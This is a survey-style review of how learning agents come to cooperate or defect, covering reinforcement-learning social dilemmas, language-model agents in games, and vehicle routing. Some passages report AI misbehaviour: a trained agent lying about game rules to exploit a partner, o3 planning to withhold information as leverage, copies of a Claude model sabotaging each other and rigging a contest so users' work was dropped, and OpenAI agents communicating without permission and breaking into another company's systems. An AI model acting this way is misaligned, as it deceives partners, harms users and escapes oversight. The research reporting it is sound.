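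When the researchers paired agents at random, the agents quickly learned to defect and never stopped. When agents could choose their partners, they also defected at first, since they had not yet learned whom to choose. From about episode 2,500, they learned to pick agents that had just cooperated and exploit them by defecting, so cooperators were chosen often but did not yet earn high rewards. From about episode 5,000, agents increasingly punished exploiters by copying a partner's last move. After about 15,000 episodes, most games ended in mutual cooperation.

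Punishing defectors put an agent at a disadvantage. Other agents see only its last move, so after it defects against a defector, they become less likely to choose it. In the third phase, agents that always cooperated received the highest rewards, although they depended on the punishers to limit exploitation. Too little exploration left the population stuck in an earlier phase, and too much reduced cooperation at the end.

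### Learning at different speeds

In *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (October 2026), Wolfe and Plotkin left the payoffs and who meets whom unchanged. Every agent plays every other, using a policy made up of two probabilities. The first, $p$, is the probability of cooperating after its partner cooperated, which they call reciprocity. The second, $q$, is the probability of cooperating after its partner defected, which they call forgiveness. Each agent repeatedly adjusts both in the direction that most increases its own average payoff.

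In a donation game with cost $c$ and benefit $b$, the direction depends on how strongly the partner reacts. If the partner is more likely by $r = p - q$ to cooperate after cooperation than after defection, an extra act of cooperation costs $c$ and brings back $br$. An agent therefore gains by cooperating more if

$$r > \frac{c}{b}$$

For the charging robots, $c = 1$ and $b = 3$, so the partner's $r$ must exceed 1/3.

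The main simulation had 2,500 agents with random starting policies and $c/b = 1/2$. When all agents had a learning rate of 0.2, the population ended in permanent defection. When the rates were spread evenly between 0.01 and 0.39, with the same average, the population approached generous tit-for-tat, a policy that always returns cooperation and forgives about half of all defections. Its payoff is close to that of universal cooperation.

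In both populations, forgiveness collapsed first, because agents do badly by cooperating with a random population. Reciprocity fell with it, but slow learners that had started with high reciprocity kept much of theirs. When no agents forgave defections any longer, the unequal population still contained enough of these slow learners to make cooperation profitable for the others. Wolfe and Plotkin confirmed that the outcome was settled by this point by swapping the learning rates there. Populations that had learned at unequal rates until then went on to cooperate even if all agents now learned at the same, sufficiently low rate, while populations that had learned at equal rates defected even if the rates now varied.

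Populations with unequal learning rates also recovered better from disturbances. In 500 simulations of each kind, they always returned to full reciprocity after random changes to some agents' policies, while populations with equal rates never did. But results were mixed in populations of ten, and at some ratios of benefit to cost no spread of learning rates was enough. The agents also calculate their gradients exactly, which real learners cannot do. Random noise in the updates had a similar effect to unequal rates in a large population, but two noisy learners alone still ended in defection.

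### Reciprocal Q-Augmentation

Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, designed an agent that teaches an ordinary learner to cooperate. It sees only its own reward. From its partner's behaviour, it learns to predict how the partner will respond to each of its actions, and it adds a second term to its value estimate:

$$Q_i^C = Q_i(s, a_i, a_j) + \alpha\, Q_i(s, \hat a_j, a_i)$$

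Here $\hat a_j$ is the partner's predicted response. The second term swaps the two roles, so the agent uses its own value function to estimate how well it would do in the partner's place. This resembles the estimated rewards of Mohamed and colleagues. A second policy is trained with the term subtracted instead of added, so it learns to harm the partner. The agent normally follows the cooperative policy. When its partner's actions have harmed it by more than a set amount, it switches to the harmful policy for a fixed number of steps and then returns to cooperation.

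The switching is essential. With the charging robots' payoffs, an agent that always cooperated earned 0.7, while its selfish partner, trained with PPO, earned 3.7. With switching, the pair's total reached 5.99 out of a possible 6, compared with 2 for two PPO agents. To reach that total, the PPO agent must have cooperated nearly all the time, even though nobody changed its reward or learning algorithm. The result was the same whether the teaching agent had trained beforehand or was still learning.

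A simplified version of Cleanup was harder. Two PPO agents earned a total of 14, a PPO agent and a switching partner earned 16, and a PPO agent and a purely cooperative partner earned 18. The results varied so much between runs that this order may not be reliable, but punishment had no clear benefit where the main difficulty was dividing the work. The method also covers only two players. In a larger group, an agent would have to identify who had defected and find a way to punish only that agent.

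### Rewards now and returns later

Someone who believes that the reward structure settles the outcome could reply that all these methods change the agents' effective incentives, and that the agents then follow those incentives as the claim predicts. To judge the reply, we need to separate the reward an agent receives at each step from the return it can expect in the long run. If a partner reacts only to the last move, one more act of cooperation changes an agent's expected return by

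$$-c + \gamma r b$$

The reward structure fixes $c$ and $b$, and the designer chooses $\gamma$, but $r$ describes the policy the partner learns. For a charging robot at $\gamma = 0.9$, cooperating lowers the return by 1 if its partner never reacts and raises it by 1.7 if its partner plays tit-for-tat. If "incentives" includes $r$, the reply is correct, but the claim loses most of its use because nobody can work out $r$, and therefore the outcome, from the scoring rule alone before training.

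In some cases, the reply is right even about the rewards themselves. The agent designed by Morri and colleagues maximises a rough estimate of both players' returns. If its predictions are accurate, $\alpha = 1/3$ has the same effect as a sharing weight of 1/4, so its cooperation is poor evidence about selfish agents. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has the same problem. It presents an update rule for shaping partners that was itself found through training. The finished rule needs only the agent's own experience and payoffs, and it ranked first in the paper's tournament. But 40% of the initial training was against copies of the rule, and there the researchers credited both agents with the average of their two returns.

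Partner choice is a mixed case because the payoffs of each game stay the same, but the designer has changed the environment so that a defection affects who will play with the agent next. Weis and colleagues changed the training partners, which also changes what an agent can expect to earn from a given policy. Wolfe and Plotkin's result is much harder to attribute to such changes. Their two populations played the same game for the same payoffs, started from the same distribution of policies, and contained only agents that pursued their own payoff. The populations ended at opposite extremes because some agents learned more slowly than others. The PPO agent that learned to cooperate with a switching partner is also good evidence, since its reward remained selfish.

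Rewards still limit what learning can achieve. At a discount factor below 1/3, even permanent punishment cannot make steady cooperation worthwhile for a charging robot. Above 1/3, the payoffs allow both cooperation and defection, and the outcome depends on the agents' memory, their partners and how they learn.

Cooperation among selfish agents matters to outsiders when the agents are sellers. Rewarding each seller only for its own profit does not guarantee competition, because a seller can punish another's price cut just as a robot can punish hogging. Martucci and colleagues cite simulations in which independent Q-learners reached collusive prices, and also the objection that the learners took implausibly long to do so.

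## Language-model agents trained and tested together

Most of the agents described so far began by acting at random, so the game's rewards shaped nearly everything they learned about cooperating. By the time a language model plays a social dilemma, it has learned to continue human text, and its developers have then trained it to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly. The game's rewards therefore act on tendencies the model already has.

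The formulas for simple learners suggest that, with this head start, two models that already hunt stag nine times out of ten would keep cooperating in the Stag Hunt under further training on individual rewards, because they begin well within the range of starting points that lead to cooperation. In a Prisoner's Dilemma without memory, the same start would only delay the decline in cooperation. But near-certain habits change so slowly that a short training run might not visibly change a strongly cooperative model.

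Language models differ in how readily they cooperate. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes them as surprisingly cooperative in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In repeated games, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 cooperated more than people do and forgave occasional defections, while GPT-4 defected for the rest of the game after the other player defected once. Extra information in the prompt easily changes these choices. When Tewolde and colleagues told models to maximise their own points, the models almost always defected in one-off games.

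### Individual rewards, summed rewards and Advantage Alignment

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a cooperative disposition survives training. The researchers fine-tuned open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with four to eight billion parameters, which played ten-round games against copies of themselves. One game was a Prisoner's Dilemma with $R = 3$, $S = 0$, $T = 5$ and $P = 1$. Its actions were renamed A and B so that the models would be less likely to recognise it. In the second, two agents divided hats, books and balls that were worth different amounts to each agent.

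The third game, Trust-and-Split, requires the agents to talk. Two agents divide ten coins, and each holds a secret hand of rock, paper or scissors. The agent with the winning hand values each coin at 10, and the other values it at 1. Each sends one message and then proposes how many coins to take. If the proposals add up to more than ten, the game divides the coins in proportion to the proposals. When the agent that values the coins more takes all of them, the pair earns 100 per round, so each agent averages 50 over many rounds. When both always claim all ten, they get five coins each and average 27.5.

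With individual rewards, every model family ended up at the greedy level in all three games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the models sometimes cooperated at first but drifted into mutual defection. Cooperation would have been a better equilibrium, at least in a game with no known end, because the discount factor was 0.9 and a partner that punished defection would have made cooperation worthwhile at any discount factor above 1/2. In Trust-and-Split, the agents told each other the truth about their hands and then claimed all the coins.

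When each agent's reward was instead the sum of both outcomes, agents in Trust-and-Split came very close to the maximum. The researchers also tried a third method, Advantage Alignment, a form of opponent shaping like LOLA. It keeps each agent's own reward but changes how the agent learns from it. The computation LOLA needs grows with the square of the number of parameters, which rules it out for a model with seven billion.

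An action's advantage is the difference between what an agent earned after taking it and what it earns on average at that point. Ordinary policy gradient makes an action more likely in proportion to the agent's own advantage. Advantage Alignment uses

$$\text{credit}_t = A_t^1 + \beta\gamma\, A_t^2 \sum_{k<t} \gamma^{\,t-k} A_k^1$$

where $A_t^1$ is the agent's advantage in the current round, $A_t^2$ is its partner's, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the added term. The sum covers the agent's advantages in earlier rounds, with recent ones counting most. If the agent has been doing well, training reinforces actions that benefit the partner. If it has been doing badly, training reinforces actions that harm the partner.

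For example, suppose cooperating now has an advantage of −1 for the agent and +3 for its partner, with $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$. After one earlier round with an advantage of +2, the credit is $-1 + 0.9 \times 3 \times 1.8 = 3.86$, so the agent becomes more likely to cooperate. After a round with an advantage of −2, the credit is −5.86, so the agent becomes less likely to cooperate. Over many games, this produces something like tit-for-tat.

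The method needs both agents' rewards during training, but the trained agent acts only on what it observes. An owner can therefore train copies of an agent against each other and later use the trained agent against unfamiliar agents without knowing their rewards.

### Who exploits whom

The researchers then paired agents from the three kinds of training to play Trust-and-Split. All the agents were versions of one Qwen model. The figures are average rewards per round over eight training runs.

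| First agent's training | Second agent's training | First agent earns | Second agent earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual reward | Individual reward | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Summed reward | Summed reward | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Summed reward | Individual reward | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Summed reward | 44.9 | 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment | Individual reward | 26.2 | 30.0 |

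The first three rows give an empirical payoff matrix with $R = 49.9$, $S = 17.5$, $T = 50.6$ and $P = 27.5$. Greed is weak, since an agent gains only 0.7 by exploiting a cooperator. Fear is stronger, since an agent with a greedy partner gets 10 less by cooperating than by being greedy too. Greed disappears at $w = 0.02$ and fear at $w = 0.30$, according to the formulas for the sharing weight. The summed reward is equivalent to $w = 0.5$, so considerably less sharing might have been enough to make cooperation the better of these two policies.

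Agents trained with Advantage Alignment gave up some of the joint reward in exchange for protection against greedy partners. They lost only a little to those partners and took somewhat more than their share from partners that never retaliated. Results were similar in the second game, where pairs of these agents earned 109.8 each, about 86% of the maximum, compared with 82.5 each for pairs of greedy agents. Against a greedy partner, they earned 82.0, while an agent programmed always to cooperate earned 68.3.

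Failed runs accounted for much of the lost joint reward. In each bargaining game, two of the eight runs ended in greedy play, and the models in those runs began producing incorrectly formatted text. If the two failed Trust-and-Split runs earned about 27.5, the other six averaged about 46. All three attempts with OLMo 3 failed, so the evidence for the method comes only from Qwen models.

Each agent also played half its training games against earlier versions of itself. This variety wasn't enough to produce cooperation, because agents became greedy in every run when Piche and colleagues kept the older partners but removed the added term from the formula. The small networks that learned to cooperate from varied partners had played against random strategies, which probably vary far more than successive versions of one model.

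An agent trained only on its own reward can easily exploit a model that tends to cooperate. The researchers trained a Qwen agent this way against a fixed copy of GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model about 17 times its size, set to reason only briefly. After roughly 50 training steps, the Qwen agent began earning more reward than its partner, whose reward fell. It had learned to lie about the rules, such as by claiming that scissors beat rock, and the larger model accepted this. In a single run against GPT-5 nano, exploitation began after about 150 steps. Against a fixed agent trained with Advantage Alignment, the same selfish training produced cooperation, because cooperating was the best response to a partner that retaliates. Telling an untrained model to play tit-for-tat worked in the Prisoner's Dilemma but not reliably in the two bargaining games.

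### Rewards for winning and rewards for particular skills

What a language model learns also depends on how closely the reward matches the behaviour its trainers want. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, trained models on games in which players have secret roles and try to work out who is on whose side. One player learned while the others stayed fixed, and its reward was 1 if its side won and 0 if it lost.

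This reward gave unreliable results. In Werewolf, where villagers vote to expel hidden wolves, the average reward peaked at 0.88 but ended at about 0.38. In Avalon, where a secret minority sabotages the group's missions, it rose only from 0.23 to 0.39. The learner receives a single number at the end of a long conversation, and that number depends on what every player said and did. The learner therefore faces a severe credit assignment problem even when it has an individual reward.

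Rewards for narrower skills worked better. A Qwen model with seven billion parameters, rewarded for how accurately it identified each player's team in Avalon, improved from 55% to 78%. In Werewolf, its score for naming the wolves after three days of discussion rose from 0.34 to 0.75, a larger gain than after one day, so it had become better at using accumulated evidence. Models also learned to steer other players' votes when rewarded for doing so, though these gains depended more on how the researchers defined the reward. Zhang and colleagues then trained all the players on one side together with both kinds of reward, which improved their play in complete games. Both skills help a wolf as much as a villager, so the training makes agents better teammates but no more cooperative with the other side.

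### Less cooperation with more reasoning and longer memory

In several other experiments, cooperation rose or fell a great deal even though nobody changed the rewards. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, compared GPT-4o with o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. The reasoning model cooperated less and was less likely to punish others for breaking a norm. In a repeated four-player public goods game, groups with reasoning models cooperated less over time and earned less in total than groups without them, even when only some members were reasoning models. A selfish player does best in a single round of that game by contributing nothing, so the reasoning models played closer to the one-round prediction.

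Longer memory can have a similar effect, even though agents need some memory to reciprocate. *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) had copies of a model play one of four dilemmas for up to 500 rounds, and varied how many past rounds they could see, from none to 80. The agents were instructed to aim for long-term reward and knew that each round had a 99% chance of being followed by another.

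When they saw no past rounds, most models defected in most games. Seeing two past rounds raised cooperation sharply, but seeing more lowered it in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92% of the time when it saw two rounds and 21% when it saw 80. Gemma-3-12B's cooperation in a trust game fell from 51% to 10%, and its total reward fell from 8.59 to 5.19. In the other ten combinations, cooperation stayed at 95% or more throughout.

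Agents that see only a short record of past rounds cannot keep responding to an old defection. A stray defection disappears from a two-round record after two rounds, but it stays in an 80-round record for 80 rounds, together with any retaliation that followed. When Liu and colleagues replaced the long record with an invented one of the same length that showed cooperation, the agents cooperated much more, so prompt length alone did not cause the decline in cooperation. The decline was also often smaller when the models answered without written reasoning.

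The researchers also fine-tuned one model, Mistral-7B, on examples of reasoning about future rounds in a public goods game. After fine-tuning, its cooperation with 80 visible rounds rose by 15 to 79 percentage points across the four games, three of which were not in the training examples. The researchers interpret this as evidence that thinking ahead protects cooperation. But 98% of the examples ended in a cooperative choice, so the model may have learned just to cooperate rather than to think ahead.

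### How later training changes cooperation

Developers build a chat model in stages, and several release the intermediate versions. *CoopShift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) used these versions to find which stage makes agents sensitive to memory. It compared three versions of each of seven models: the base model, which has only learned to predict text; a version fine-tuned on example answers; and a final version trained on preferences or rewards. Copies of each version played one another for 200 rounds. In the table, the first column of results averages six two-action games, and the last two columns show how often agents cooperated when they could see 40 past rounds.

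| Version | Change in cooperation when visible rounds rise from 2 to 40 | Donation game, highest to lowest benefit | Public goods game, highest to lowest return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | −1 point | 54% to 54% | 60% to 57% |
| Fine-tuned on examples | −8 points | 16% to 13% | 43% to 34% |
| Trained on preferences or rewards | −11 points | 12% to 9% | 42% to 31% |

Most of the change came from training on the examples, before any training on preferences or rewards, so reinforcement learning alone does not explain why finished chat models cooperate less.

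In the donation game, the base models cooperated about half the time whether the benefit was large or small, as an agent choosing at random would. A model that responds little to the payoffs may also respond little to its partner's record. Later training may therefore have made the models more responsive to everything in the prompt, including reasons to defect. This explanation doesn't fit every game, since base models volunteered 81% of the time when volunteering reduced their payoff a little and 70% when it reduced it a lot. In the Traveler's Dilemma, the later versions cooperated more than the base models.

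### Contributions that ignore the risk

A habit of cooperating can also be too rigid. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) gave each of six players 40 units. In each of ten rounds, a player could put 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool. If the pool ended below 120 units, a catastrophe would destroy all remaining units with probability $p$. If every player contributes an equal share of 20 units, each keeps the other 20 for certain. If nobody contributes, each keeps an average of $40(1-p)$. Contributing therefore leaves the group better off only when $p$ is above 1/2.

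The researchers tested five commercial models in groups of identical copies. Four paid almost the same amount at every positive risk, roughly the equal share of 20, while Grok 4.20 paid far more. Four of the five models also paid when $p = 0$, where paying loses money and helps nobody. Strong risk aversion could explain a steady contribution at any positive risk, but not a contribution at $p = 0$. The table shows the average total each player paid. In the last three columns, the prompt used neutral wording and told players that only their own final cash mattered.

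| Model | No risk, original prompt | No risk, own cash only | 10% risk, own cash only | 90% risk, own cash only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

Neutral wording alone hardly changed the payments at zero risk, so the stated goal made the difference. Even with that goal, only GPT-5.6 Luna moved from paying little at low risk to paying its full share at high risk. Three of the models usually identified the choice with the higher expected payoff when asked separately, but kept paying the same amount when they played.

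A fixed habit can work well among copies of the same model but fail when a different model joins the group. Groups of six Gemini agents always reached the target. When one Qwen agent replaced a Gemini agent, only 11 of 30 groups reached it, because Qwen usually paid nothing in the last round and the others had paid just enough that the group still needed Qwen's last payment.

Rewarding the highest earner would not reliably correct this. All members of a group face the same catastrophe, so the one that contributes least always has the group's highest expected payoff. When Huynh and colleagues simulated agents copying higher earners within a single group at 90% risk, they reached the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% when the models were chosen at random. In a larger population, copying favoured Gemini at moderate and high risk because it depended on agents' average payoffs across many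 groups.

### Help that costs nothing

Some models fail to cooperate even when they have no selfish reason to refuse. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, built a game in which ten copies of a model hold different pieces of information. Each task requires four pieces, and an agent can ask the others for any it lacks. Sending a piece costs nothing, and the sender keeps a copy. Only the agent that completes a task earns money for it, but every agent is instructed to cooperate and maximise the group's total revenue.

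A simple program that always asks, sends and submits at the first opportunity completes about 204 tasks. To distinguish agents that were unwilling to help from those that were unable to do the work, the researchers automated either the requests or the replies. They also tested giving senders a bonus of 10% of a task's value for every piece they shared. The table gives each result as a percentage of the program's result.

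| Model | Ordinary game | Automatic requests | Automatic replies | Bonus for sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 | 49 |
| GPT-5 mini | 39 | 19 | 95 | 67 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 | 60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 | 62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 | 80 |

With automatic replies, o3 did nearly as well as the program, so it understood the task, and poor sharing held it back. In 39% of its private notes, it planned to withhold information or use it as leverage, though nothing in the game rewarded bargaining. The notes of Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro contained no such plans. The bonus nearly tripled o3's output but did little for models that already shared freely. It was also larger than it sounds, since a task with four missing pieces could earn the senders 40% of its value.

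Yadav and colleagues treat the results with automatic requests as direct evidence of withholding. That interpretation fits o3 better than o3-mini, which answered 95% of requests in the ordinary game and did much worse when the requests became automatic. The large number of requests may have changed o3-mini's behaviour. All these models date from 2025, and newer ones can behave very differently. For example, Fable 5 gave up some of its own payoff to protect a partner in Malenfant's experiment.

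Explicitly telling the models to request what they needed, send what others asked for and submit immediately also helped. It raised o3's output by 83% and doubled GPT-5 mini's. A designer who finds a model withholding information can therefore try clearer instructions before changing the rewards.

### Copies of one model in conflict

Copies of a model tend to make the same choice in the same situation, so if one agent makes a mistake, the others may make it too. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which agents had to get jobs through a shared queue with limited capacity. The agents had no other way to coordinate, and they soon wrote programs that checked the queue 30 times a second. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs. Checking more often improves an agent's chances if the others don't, but when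 all of them do it, very few jobs get through.

In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with communication, the copies settled on one strategy and all defected at the same time, which sharply lowered their rewards. If copies always act alike, they can only all cooperate or all defect, and cooperating is better for all of them, but the agents did not take advantage of this. In a pricing game, however, copies readily cooperated to keep prices high.

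In another test, three copies of a Claude model each had instructions to rewrite the same program in a different language, so they could not all succeed. None knew about the others at first. Over four hours, agents from every model version tested came to see the others as saboteurs and began to sabotage them in return, disabling accounts and stopping one another's software.

Anthropic ran the test 120 times with each model, using the same instructions throughout, and how the fights ended depended on the model. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, while 98% of those with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. Mythos agents often locked the others out before negotiating, so the results don't simply show that stronger models are gentler.

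Some truces served users poorly. Several groups of Mythos 5 agents agreed to hold a speed contest between the three languages, and the agent working in Rust looked for measures that seemed neutral but would favour Rust. The losing agents accepted the result and abandoned the work their users had asked for. In other runs, the agents explained the conflict and asked a human to decide, which served users better.

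### Whether trained cooperation spreads

Agents trained on a shared reward may keep cooperating when they no longer share one. In Trust-and-Split, this happened within a single game, where agents with summed rewards kept giving coins to greedy partners at their own expense. Evidence from unfamiliar games is mixed. Zarov and colleagues found that as Avalon-M1's shared-reward training went on, the share of agents hunting stag in an eight-player Stag Hunt fell from 98% to 56%, while spending to harm a rival team fell from 56% of the agents' tokens to about 11%. The agents that chose the hare mostly cited fear in the technical sense, meaning the risk that too few others would join the hunt.

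OpenAI trains its most advanced models to exchange information through an official collaboration tool when they work on a task together. In a review of past training runs, it found rare cases in which agents without the tool had improvised other ways to communicate, and training had then reinforced this. OpenAI believes the behaviour began as a generalisation from training with the tool, where collaborating was beneficial. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but the more serious kinds, such as sharing data that agents were not supposed to share, became much more common.

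In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately on a security test communicated without permission and broke into another company's systems, and some risked their own chance of success to help the group, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*. An agent trained only on individual rewards has no obvious reason to risk its own success for the group, so one hypothesis is that OpenAI had trained the model on a group reward.

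The arithmetic behind the hypothesis is simple. Suppose $n$ agents work on separate tasks. One of them can give up its own chance $s$ of succeeding in order to raise each of the others' chances by $d$. Under an individual reward, it loses $s$. Under a summed reward, it gains if

$$(n-1)\,d > s$$

With five agents, an agent with a 10% chance of success should give it up if this adds 5 percentage points to each of the others' chances, because the expected number of successes rises by 0.1. In a group of a thousand, the sacrifice would need to add only about 0.01 percentage points to each of the others' chances. If training had repeatedly rewarded such choices, agents might keep making them in a test that scored each agent separately.

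Other explanations don't require this kind of group reward. Developers also train agents as assistants to a lead agent, and may reward them for the lead agent's result. Such an assistant has no score of its own to give up. It learns to do what it is asked, and might then do the same when a peer asks. If this is the cause, agents should make sacrifices when peers ask them to, whereas a habit learned from group reward should depend more on how much the group stands to gain.

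An agent that expects to fail also loses almost nothing by helping, and Axios quotes one that judged its own chances of success to be close to zero. Individual rewards could have reinforced communication if exchanging information helped each agent with its own task, though this would not explain why an agent would risk its own success. Finally, a model may have learned self-sacrifice from human writing, which contains many examples of it.

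The explanations are also compatible, and the public evidence isn't enough to tell which of them apply. OpenAI has said that collaborating was beneficial in its multi-agent training, but the reward it used is not public. Collaboration could have been beneficial because the agents shared a total score, because only the lead agent's result counted, or because information from others raised each agent's own score. Only a shared total score would have rewarded an agent for giving up a score of its own.

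## Routing vehicles on shared roads

When a driver chooses a busy road, their car slows down the cars already on it. In simple road networks, researchers can calculate exactly how much time drivers lose when each chooses the fastest route for themselves.

### Pigou's two roads

The economist Arthur Pigou described the simplest case in 1920. Two roads lead from a suburb to a city. The wide road always takes an hour. The narrow road's travel time, in hours, equals the fraction of drivers who use it, so it takes 30 minutes if half of them do and an hour if they all do.

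The narrow road is faster as long as anyone uses the wide one, so drivers keep switching to it until everyone is on it and every trip takes an hour. This traffic pattern, in which no driver gains by switching routes, is called the user equilibrium.

If a fraction $x$ of the drivers uses the narrow road, the average trip in hours is

$$x \cdot x + (1-x) \cdot 1$$

The average travel time is lowest at $x = 1/2$, where half the drivers take 30 minutes and half take an hour. The average is then 45 minutes, and nobody's trip is longer than before. This split is the system optimum, but it does not last if drivers are selfish, because anyone on the wide road can save almost 30 minutes by switching. In the technical sense, the problem involves greed but not fear, because a driver who leaves the crowded narrow road for the wide one loses nothing.

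A toll can close the gap. If a road takes $\ell(x)$ hours, one more driver delays the others on it by a total of

$$x\,\ell'(x)$$

where $\ell'(x)$ is the rate at which the travel time rises with traffic. On the narrow road this equals $x$, or 30 minutes at the optimum. With a toll worth 30 minutes, the narrow road costs a driver 30 minutes of driving plus the toll, the same as an hour on the wide road, and half the drivers choose each.

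However, each driver's travel time and toll still add up to the equivalent of an hour. The tolls offset the entire average saving of 15 minutes, so drivers benefit only if the road authority returns the money or spends it on something they value.

Roughgarden and Tardos (2001) proved in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?* that if travel times rise linearly with traffic, total travel time at the user equilibrium is at most 4/3 of the total at the system optimum, however large the network. Pigou's example reaches this limit, with 60 minutes at the equilibrium and 45 at the optimum. The ratio can be higher if roads slow down more sharply as they fill. Transport planners commonly assume that travel times depend on the fourth power of traffic, and for that case *Selfish Routing and the Price of Anarchy* (Roughgarden, 2007) gives a limit of about 2.15.

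When drivers route selfishly, a new road can make every trip longer, as Dietrich Braess discovered in 1968. Suppose two routes each consist of a wide stretch that always takes an hour and a narrow stretch that takes $x$ hours when a fraction $x$ of the drivers use it. Drivers split evenly, and every trip takes 90 minutes. The city then builds a shortcut that takes no time and lets drivers use both narrow stretches while avoiding the wide ones. The first driver to try it needs only about 60 minutes. Once everyone follows, each narrow stretch takes an hour and every trip takes two. Going back to an old route also takes two hours, so nobody gains by giving up the shortcut.

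### Adding other people's delays to the reward

A vehicle that learns its route by trial and error normally receives its own travel time as a penalty. If all vehicles learn successfully from this reward, they end up at the user equilibrium. To steer them towards the system optimum, a designer can build the toll into the reward:

$$r_i = -e_i - \beta\, m_i$$

Here $e_i$ is the vehicle's own travel time, $m_i$ is the total delay it imposes on everyone else, and $\beta$ is the weight on that delay. The vehicle pays no money for the delay it causes.

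On Pigou's roads, a vehicle with this reward acts as if the narrow road takes $x + \beta x$ hours, so the share of vehicles on that road settles at $1/(1+\beta)$.

| Weight β | Share on the narrow road | Average trip |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 60 minutes |
| 0.1 | 91% | 55 minutes |
| 0.5 | 67% | 47 minutes |
| 1 | 50% | 45 minutes |
| 2 | 33% | 47 minutes |

Half the full weight brings most of the benefit. Çolak, Lima and González reached a similar conclusion in *Understanding congested travel in urban areas*, where moderate concern for the common good was enough to save a lot of time when routes were centrally planned in models of real cities. At $\beta = 2$, vehicles avoid the narrow road too much, and the average trip gets longer again.

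No simple formula gives the delay $m_i$ in a real city, but a simulation can measure it. The simulator runs a day of traffic, then removes one vehicle and reruns the day with everyone else's routes and departure times unchanged. The difference in the other vehicles' total travel time is the delay the removed vehicle caused. Suppose 100 cars are all on Pigou's narrow road, where each car adds 0.6 minutes to every trip. Removing one car saves the other 99 cars 0.6 minutes each, so that car caused 59.4 minutes of delay. At $\beta = 1$, the car is penalized for its own 60-minute trip plus this delay, a total of 119.4 minutes, so it learns to take the wide road. This is a difference reward in which the default action is to stay off the road.

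The drawback is that each learning vehicle needs its own simulation rerun for every day of training. With 400 vehicles and 10,000 days, that is four million reruns.

### Faster learning towards the same goal

Psarou, Gorczyca and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, tested this kind of reward on a small network with 22 vehicles and two routes. One route is shorter, but its drivers must give way where the two routes meet. The other is slightly longer and has priority. The experiment had three stages:

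1. All 22 vehicles had simulated human drivers, who learned over 200 days to take the shorter route.
2. Automated vehicles replaced ten of them and learned their routes from scratch, while the remaining human drivers kept their habits.
3. The researchers measured travel times over the last 100 days, when the automated vehicles no longer explored.

The automated vehicles used one of three algorithms: UCB, which favours routes that look good or have seldom been tried; MAPPO, a version of PPO that trains the agents together; and IDQN, in which each vehicle has its own deep Q-network. Some vehicles were rewarded only for reducing their own travel time, while others were also rewarded for reducing the delay they caused, either to the other automated vehicles or to everyone. The table gives average travel times in seconds, with automated vehicles first and human drivers second.

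| Algorithm | Own time only | Plus delay to automated vehicles | Plus delay to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCB | 65.7 / 65.1 | 57.9 / 51.7 | 57.9 / 51.2 |
| MAPPO | 62.0 / 64.4 | 57.8 / 51.9 | 57.7 / 51.1 |
| IDQN | 64.1 / 70.3 | 56.8 / 50.9 | 59.2 / 51.7 |

Both groups had shorter trips with all three algorithms when the automated vehicles took into account the delays they caused. Results were similar when traffic conditions varied randomly from day to day.

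In the two-route network, every vehicle does best, for itself and for the group, by taking the shorter route. The user equilibrium is therefore already the system optimum, so the network does not have Pigou's problem and this result does not solve it. Psarou and colleagues chose the network because its equilibrium is optimal, and they checked all 1,024 combinations of routes for the ten automated vehicles. With selfish rewards there was one equilibrium, and adding the social term did not change it.

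The selfish vehicles therefore had the right goal but failed to reach it. A vehicle that tries the longer route makes others give way, which makes the shorter route look worse to them while they are still learning. In one combination of routes, a vehicle with priority held up another by 21 seconds. Vehicles could also delay others that had set off before them. The social term makes the longer route much less rewarding, because a vehicle that takes it is penalized for the delays it causes as well as for its own lost time. With some algorithms and large weights, the vehicles came close to the optimum after about 100 days of training.

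The weight in the main experiments was 200, far above the values in the Pigou example, but the two are not directly comparable because the formula in this study compresses each delay into a range between −1 and 1. A delay of 3 seconds therefore counts almost as much as one of 60, and in practice a vehicle's penalty is roughly 200 for each other vehicle it delays. Such a large weight does no harm if avoiding delays to others also shortens the vehicle's own trip. In the Pigou example these aims conflict, and a weight of that size would keep almost every vehicle off the narrow road.

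Psarou and colleagues also tried the method on the road network of Saint-Arnoult, where the user equilibrium and the system optimum differ. Ten of the 111 vehicles were automated. Each chose among three routes and learned with UCB for 300 days, with the weight set to 0.3.

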